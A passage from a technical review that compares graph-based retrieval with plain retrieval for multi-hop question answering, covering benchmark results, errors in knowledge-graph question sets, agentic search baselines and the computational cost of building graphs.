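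In *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in which every system searched the same documents. These are the average F1 scores on the same three multi-hop sets, with a single search.

| Method | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Dense retrieval, reranked | 54.7 | 58.1 |
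| LightRAG | 43.7 | 35.3 |
| RAPTOR | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 56.0 | 59.7 |

Here RAPTOR had no consistent advantage over dense retrieval, while HippoRAG 2 beat it by 3.5 points with one model and 1.7 with the other. Reranking the dense results reduced the 3.5-point lead to 1.3.

To estimate how much of the RAGSearch gap the corpus could explain, we need to compare RAGSearch with Li and colleagues' results on the same measure. RAGSearch's main measure may favour graph systems, because a long answer is more likely to contain the reference. By F1, the graph systems' single-search lead on HotpotQA and MuSiQue falls from about 27 points to 13. In Li and colleagues' results, HippoRAG 2 is about two points ahead of dense retrieval on those two sets. If the graph's real advantage in RAGSearch were also two points, the corpus could account for the other 11.

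That is a rough upper estimate, since the models and retrievers also differ. But RAGSearch reports similar recall for dense retrieval (79.4%) and HippoRAG 2 (80.3%) with Search-o1 on HotpotQA, so the larger corpus doesn't seem to have hurt dense retrieval much. The paper doesn't explain exactly how it measured recall, though, and if retrieving one relevant passage was enough, these figures are weak evidence about multi-hop questions. Researchers would have to run dense retrieval on the same paragraphs as the graphs to settle the matter.

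The small gap on general questions doesn't rule out the corpus explanation, because those question sets don't all come with the same kind of short paragraph list, and the paper doesn't describe what the graph systems searched instead.

Results for the same graph system also vary widely between papers. In *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), GraphRAG was level with dense retrieval on HotpotQA but nearly ten points behind on 2WikiMultiHopQA. LightRAG was almost five points ahead of dense retrieval on MuSiQue in that paper, but Li and colleagues found it far behind on MuSiQue with both of their models. *SEARCH-R* (2026) reports a MuSiQue F1 of 21.4 for GraphRAG and 29.8 for plain retrieval, and attributes GraphRAG's lower score to inconsistent extraction of entities and relations. We should therefore be wary of any general conclusion about graph retrieval that rests on one or two systems.

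### Finding evidence or rearranging it

A graph can help a model find passages, or it can restate information already in them. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) tested these uses separately with the same graph.

The plain system retrieved the three chunks most similar to the question. One variant added triples about entities in the question, but only from sources already retrieved. The other added no triples and used the graph to fetch up to two more chunks from articles linked to entities in the question. The test used 50 bridge questions and 50 comparison questions from HotpotQA. The results are averages across four models.

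| Questions and method | All needed articles retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, plain retrieval | 22% | 48.5% |
| Bridge, with triples added | 22% | 50.5% |
| Bridge, with linked chunks added | 46% | 65.5% |
| Comparison, plain retrieval | 86% | 92% |
| Comparison, with triples added | 86% | 91% |
| Comparison, with linked chunks added | 98% | 93% |

Fetching linked chunks raised accuracy on bridge questions by 17 points, and every model improved. Adding triples raised accuracy by only two points, and a language model judge rated the answers less faithful to the evidence.

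The extra evidence can account for most of the 17 points. With plain retrieval, the models answered 97.7% of bridge questions correctly when they had all the needed articles and 34.6% when they didn't. If those rates stayed the same while the share with complete evidence rose to 46%, accuracy would be

$$0.46 \times 0.977 + 0.54 \times 0.346 \approx 0.636.$$

That is a gain of about 15 points, though the figure is approximate because questions whose evidence is hard to find may also be harder to answer.

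But the graph version could use five chunks and the plain version only three, and Jonah and colleagues didn't test plain retrieval with five. They argue that a longer prompt alone would also have helped with comparison questions, but the models already answered 92% of those correctly, which left little room for improvement. Some of the 17-point gain may therefore come from the extra text, as it did in Han and colleagues' first comparison.

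The 34.6% also means that a retrieval system can get credit for answers the models remembered or guessed, even when it failed to find the evidence.

Jonah and colleagues found similar results with questions that connect two computer science papers. The linked chunks raised accuracy by 4 to 28 points, depending on the model. They wrote the questions around entities that appeared in at least two papers in the graph, so the graph almost certainly contained the link.

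Almost all the gain on bridge questions came from a single step from an entity in the question to a linked article. A second step completed the evidence for only one more question. For bridge questions, a simple index of which articles mention which names might do nearly as well as a full graph.

### Faulty knowledge-graph questions

Another problem with testing systems on an existing knowledge graph is that many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 public sets by hand. They judged an average of 57% of the sampled questions correct across the 16 sets, with 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, the two most widely used sets. Around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 relied on one or both of these two.

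WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. It also lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, although he left office in 2016. Another question is what George Wilson does for a living, without specifying which George Wilson. Exact-match scoring also rejects correct answers, such as "Australian dollar" when the reference answer is "AUD".

Outdated reference answers can favour graph systems. WebQSP and CWQ use Freebase, a knowledge graph that closed in 2016. A program that looks up Peru's president in Freebase may well return Humala and get full marks, while a system that searches current web pages is marked wrong. A high score on WebQSP could partly reflect agreement with Freebase's mistakes.

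Even a set with accurate answers may be too easy. Zhang and colleagues judged 98.7% of their FreeBaseQA sample correct, but GPT-4o answered about 90% of the questions without using the graph.

The wording of a question can also contradict the graph. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) describes a question in the PathQuestion set that calls Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. someone's daughter. A system that reads the question carefully would have reason to reject the correct path.

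Zhang and colleagues generated a cleaner set of 10,787 questions from Wikidata. A language model wrote each question from a group of linked triples, and a program kept it only if a Wikidata query returned the expected answer. When they checked 300 questions, 96% were correct.

The new set still doesn't test how systems handle missing triples, one of the main weaknesses of knowledge graphs, because a Wikidata query can reach the answer to every question in it. Real users ask questions without knowing which triples exist. A fairer test would delete some of the needed triples, or start from documents and make each system build its own graph. When Han and colleagues started from documents, about a third of the answers were missing from the graph.

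### Plain search with better agents

Newer agents may need less help from a graph, because they can search repeatedly and look up exact names. *SAG2* (October 2026) tests this on MuSiQue with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent. Under the same search budget, it compares ordinary keyword search and dense retrieval with SAG2, a search tool that matches keywords, scores the results as evidence and adds terms from them to the search.

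A single keyword search found 54.5% of the needed passages in its top ten results. Letting the agent search repeatedly with the same simple tool raised this to about 84%, and dense retrieval did equally well. With SAG2 as its tool, the agent found about 92%. The specialised tool therefore added seven or eight points, compared with the 20 or 30 that separate graph and dense systems in RAGSearch. These figures measure retrieved passages, not correct answers.

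Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested commercial agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 116 questions about long conversations. The agents generally did better with grep, which searches for exact text, than with embedding search. The results also depended heavily on the program that ran the agent and on how it presented the search results. The study didn't test a graph system, so it doesn't show that grep can replace one. But it suggests that embedding search may be too weak a baseline when the agent can choose its own search terms.

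The same problem affects *Retrieval as Reasoning*, whose system, LLM-Wiki, scored 12.9 points higher than dense retrieval on MuSiQue. LLM-Wiki lets an agent follow up on what it finds, while the paper describes its strong baselines as single-shot. The gain could come from the extra searches, how LLM-Wiki organises the information, or both.

No controlled comparison of graph and plain retrieval seems to use the leading models of late 2026. The largest models in RAGSearch and in the tests by Han and by Li have between 32 and 72 billion parameters, and all date from 2024. A current model with a search tool and plenty of time might find most bridge passages without a graph. But it might also make better use of a graph, as the 70B model did with the one GPT-4o built.

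### When a graph has been worth its cost

Graphs have helped most with questions whose evidence ordinary retrieval misses. The bridge questions in Jonah and colleagues' test show this most clearly, and HippoRAG 2's results on novels are another example. On questions that need a single fact, graphs have brought little or no gain and sometimes made the answers worse. Before building a graph, a team could check how often its existing search misses passages needed to answer a sample of real questions, because a graph adds little if the search rarely misses any.

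The more successful systems use the graph to find the original text, as HippoRAG 2 does. Replacing the text with triples caused the largest losses in Han and colleagues' tests. Exact lookup is the exception because it requires triples.

The type of link also matters. Li and colleagues connected passages that a language model judged to add useful information to each other. Weighting the links by this judgement instead of by similarity raised average F1 by 4.1 points, with the same passages connected and the same search method. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that structure is worth using only when the reasoning follows it and the structure provides information that similarity can't. They add that each new embedding model makes this harder.

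Whether such gains justify the extra preparation time depends on how often people use the collection and how often it changes. On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare plain retrieval and 5,560 seconds to build GraphRAG's communities. GraphRAG's local search then took 1,249 seconds to retrieve results for the questions, compared with 1,724 for plain retrieval. At those speeds, users would have to run the whole question set more than 11 times before GraphRAG saved any time overall, and as many times again after each rebuild.

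HippoRAG 2 used more tokens than plain retrieval at both stages. On LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, Han and colleagues measured a total of 221 million tokens for HippoRAG 2 and 33 million for plain retrieval. HippoRAG 2 scored five points higher on questions about several documents but four points lower on questions about one. On LoCoMo, where few questions require a bridge entity, it used 3.5 times as many tokens and scored just over one point higher.

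Uses of a graph that take less computation are easier to justify. The linked chunks in Jonah and colleagues' test added fewer than 200 tokens to each question, not counting the computation needed to build the graph. *RLM-on-KG* (2026) estimates that following one link from each search result takes about 2,000 tokens and less than a second, the same as an ordinary vector search. Having a language model explore the graph step by step takes about 50,000 tokens and two to five minutes. For most questions it would make sense to start with plain retrieval, follow a link if a needed passage is missing, and use the model-guided search only for the few questions that still lack evidence.
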